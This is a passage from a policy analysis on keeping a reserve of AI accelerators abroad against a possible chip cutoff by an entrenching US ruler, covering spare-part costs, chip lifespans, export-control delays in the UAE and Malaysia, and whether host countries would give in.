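The cost estimates for spares are probably too high, because the price per accelerator includes a share of the building and network. Data from heavily used chips also gives some support to the lower failure rate. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4 percent of them ever had a double-bit memory error. That figure covers one kind of fault and doesn't count replacements, but it makes a 9 percent annual loss look unlikely for a well-run cluster.

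The staff figure is the least certain. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate tens of millions of dollars a year, but that is for a national program that tests models and trains people to operate them, which is broader than staffing one site. Foreign staff add another dependence, because a ruler can order citizens home. By one estimate in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Singapore.

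Lost rent can easily exceed the cost of all the stored parts and fuel. In September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, or about $28,700 a year if rented continuously (정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An owner could recover much of this rent by leasing out the chips until a crisis, but would then have to keep them connected and practice disconnecting them. Removing the customers might also take time.

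#### Chips that lose value

Buying chips early means owning older ones when the crisis comes, but prices for older models have held up better than many people expected. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that older chips would sell too cheaply to justify assuming a useful life of five or six years, and that H100s would become uneconomic in places short of power once Blackwell chips were plentiful. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for capacity in 2026, despite predictions that rents would fall steeply. The H100, launched in 2022, was renting in September for about half as much as the newer B200. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts that run into 2029 for A100s, a 2020 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

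These prices reflect a shortage and could fall quickly when it ends. Resale value matters less to a reserve's owner than whether the chips can still do the work, which depends partly on software support. Nvidia's CUDA 13.0 dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025, about eight years after launch, so even a customer on good terms with Nvidia eventually has to keep old software or buy new chips.

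Doubling the purchase delays the decline in the reserve's share by only nine months, so for a reserve that only has to run finished models, the money is much better spent on spares, fuel and staff.

### Why an early cutoff does more damage

Suppose the owner plans to buy the 10,000 accelerators in four equal deliveries. If Washington refuses to sell after the first, the reserve has 2,500. If it refuses after the last, the reserve has 10,000, and would still have 6,240 five years later even if it lost 9 percent a year. A refusal during stocking can therefore shrink the reserve more than five years of losses at that pessimistic rate.

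A government can also delay deliveries without announcing a ban, and the buyer can't easily tell a slow approval from a refusal. Washington did this with the UAE, reportedly approving G42's 35,000 chips in November 2025 only after the Commerce Department had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Just Security writes that only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived by the following July.

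On July 14, 2026, the department moved the UAE into the same export category as close allies, lifting the license requirement. Emirati companies can now buy far more chips, without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Just Security notes that a change in relations or in Washington's leadership could reverse the decision. Before any reversal, a reserve in the UAE could fill up quickly, and a later ruler would have few conditions to enforce on the chips already there.

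The same applies to what the owner stores on the machines. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping lawfully obtained copies, and the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site to stay open.

Acting early also has drawbacks for the ruler. Cutting off a country that has done nothing wrong alerts every other potential host, and the ruler may not yet control the courts and agencies at home. But waiting gives the owner time to stock up, and if the owner buys at an ordinary commercial pace through a university or a public cloud project, the ruler may not recognize the reserve until it is complete.

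### The case that the host would give in

The table's weakest assumption is that the host protects the reserve. Even an isolated cluster with years of spares is on the host's land, so the host's police can enter and turn it off.

The host could also lose far more than the ruler was asking it to give up. Domino Theory's *Malaysia's Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project* lists planned or announced investments in Malaysia by Oracle, Amazon, Nvidia and Google totaling about $19 billion. A reserve of 10,000 accelerators would be worth around 2 percent of that. If Washington threatened the other projects, a Malaysian minister would struggle to justify keeping the reserve.

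Malaysia has already backed away from a much smaller project. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips. The government disowned her remarks the next day, after the White House noticed the project. Analysts linked the reversal to Malaysia's negotiations with Washington over tariffs and chip exports, which were then under way. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* interprets this as a choice to tighten controls rather than risk being seen as a weak link.

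The UAE, which has far more money, also accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. If governments make such concessions to an ordinary administration, they might make larger ones to a ruler who could also withdraw military protection.

This evidence is limited because disowning a private company's project is much easier than shutting down machines that the host wanted, and because analysts inferred the link to American pressure. Malaysia and the UAE were also trading away things they valued less than American chips, whereas a host that had taken in a reserve out of fear of the ruler would be giving up part of its own defense.

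### The case that the reserve would survive

Hosts can bargain too. The UAE complained openly about delays before the July rule, then got nearly everything it wanted without visibly making any new security commitment or concession on China. Its money, its support in the Iran war and its financial ties to the president's family may all have helped. A ruler who needs a host's investments or military bases may decide that closing one data center isn't worth a dispute with the host.

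Each cutoff also gives other countries a reason to leave the ruler's suppliers. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes how the order to Anthropic set off a search for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

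Those systems took many years, and an entrencher might need only two. The EU's proposed cloud law would also be too slow, since it aims to triple Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years. A government that expects to compete for customers in ten years therefore has more reason to fear losing them than a ruler trying to win quickly does.

Europe could retaliate sooner. American companies provide two-thirds of the EU's cloud services, so the EU could hurt them with taxes or restrictions under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for answering economic threats. CSIS notes that this would need support from 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Members that depend on American troops might refuse.

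China can act faster because it has already written the rules. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause on its October 2025 rare earth controls by two months, to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until January 27 (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). A ruler in Washington who started widespread cutoffs would risk China ending both pauses within weeks. So far, though, Beijing has used these controls to bargain for itself, and it might trade the reserve away for lower tariffs.

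Suppliers may also secretly sell to the reserve. A Japanese parts maker or an Emirati dealer can profit from doing so, and the ruler has to find and punish each one that does. At the lower loss rate, the reserve needs only about 45 replacement accelerators a year, far fewer than smugglers have already brought into China.

An owner can make a host's surrender less damaging by putting 5,000 accelerators in each of two countries that depend on different allies. The ruler would then have to persuade both governments. But the owner would need a second building, a second trained team and another stock of parts, and would probably still lose half the machines if one host gave in.
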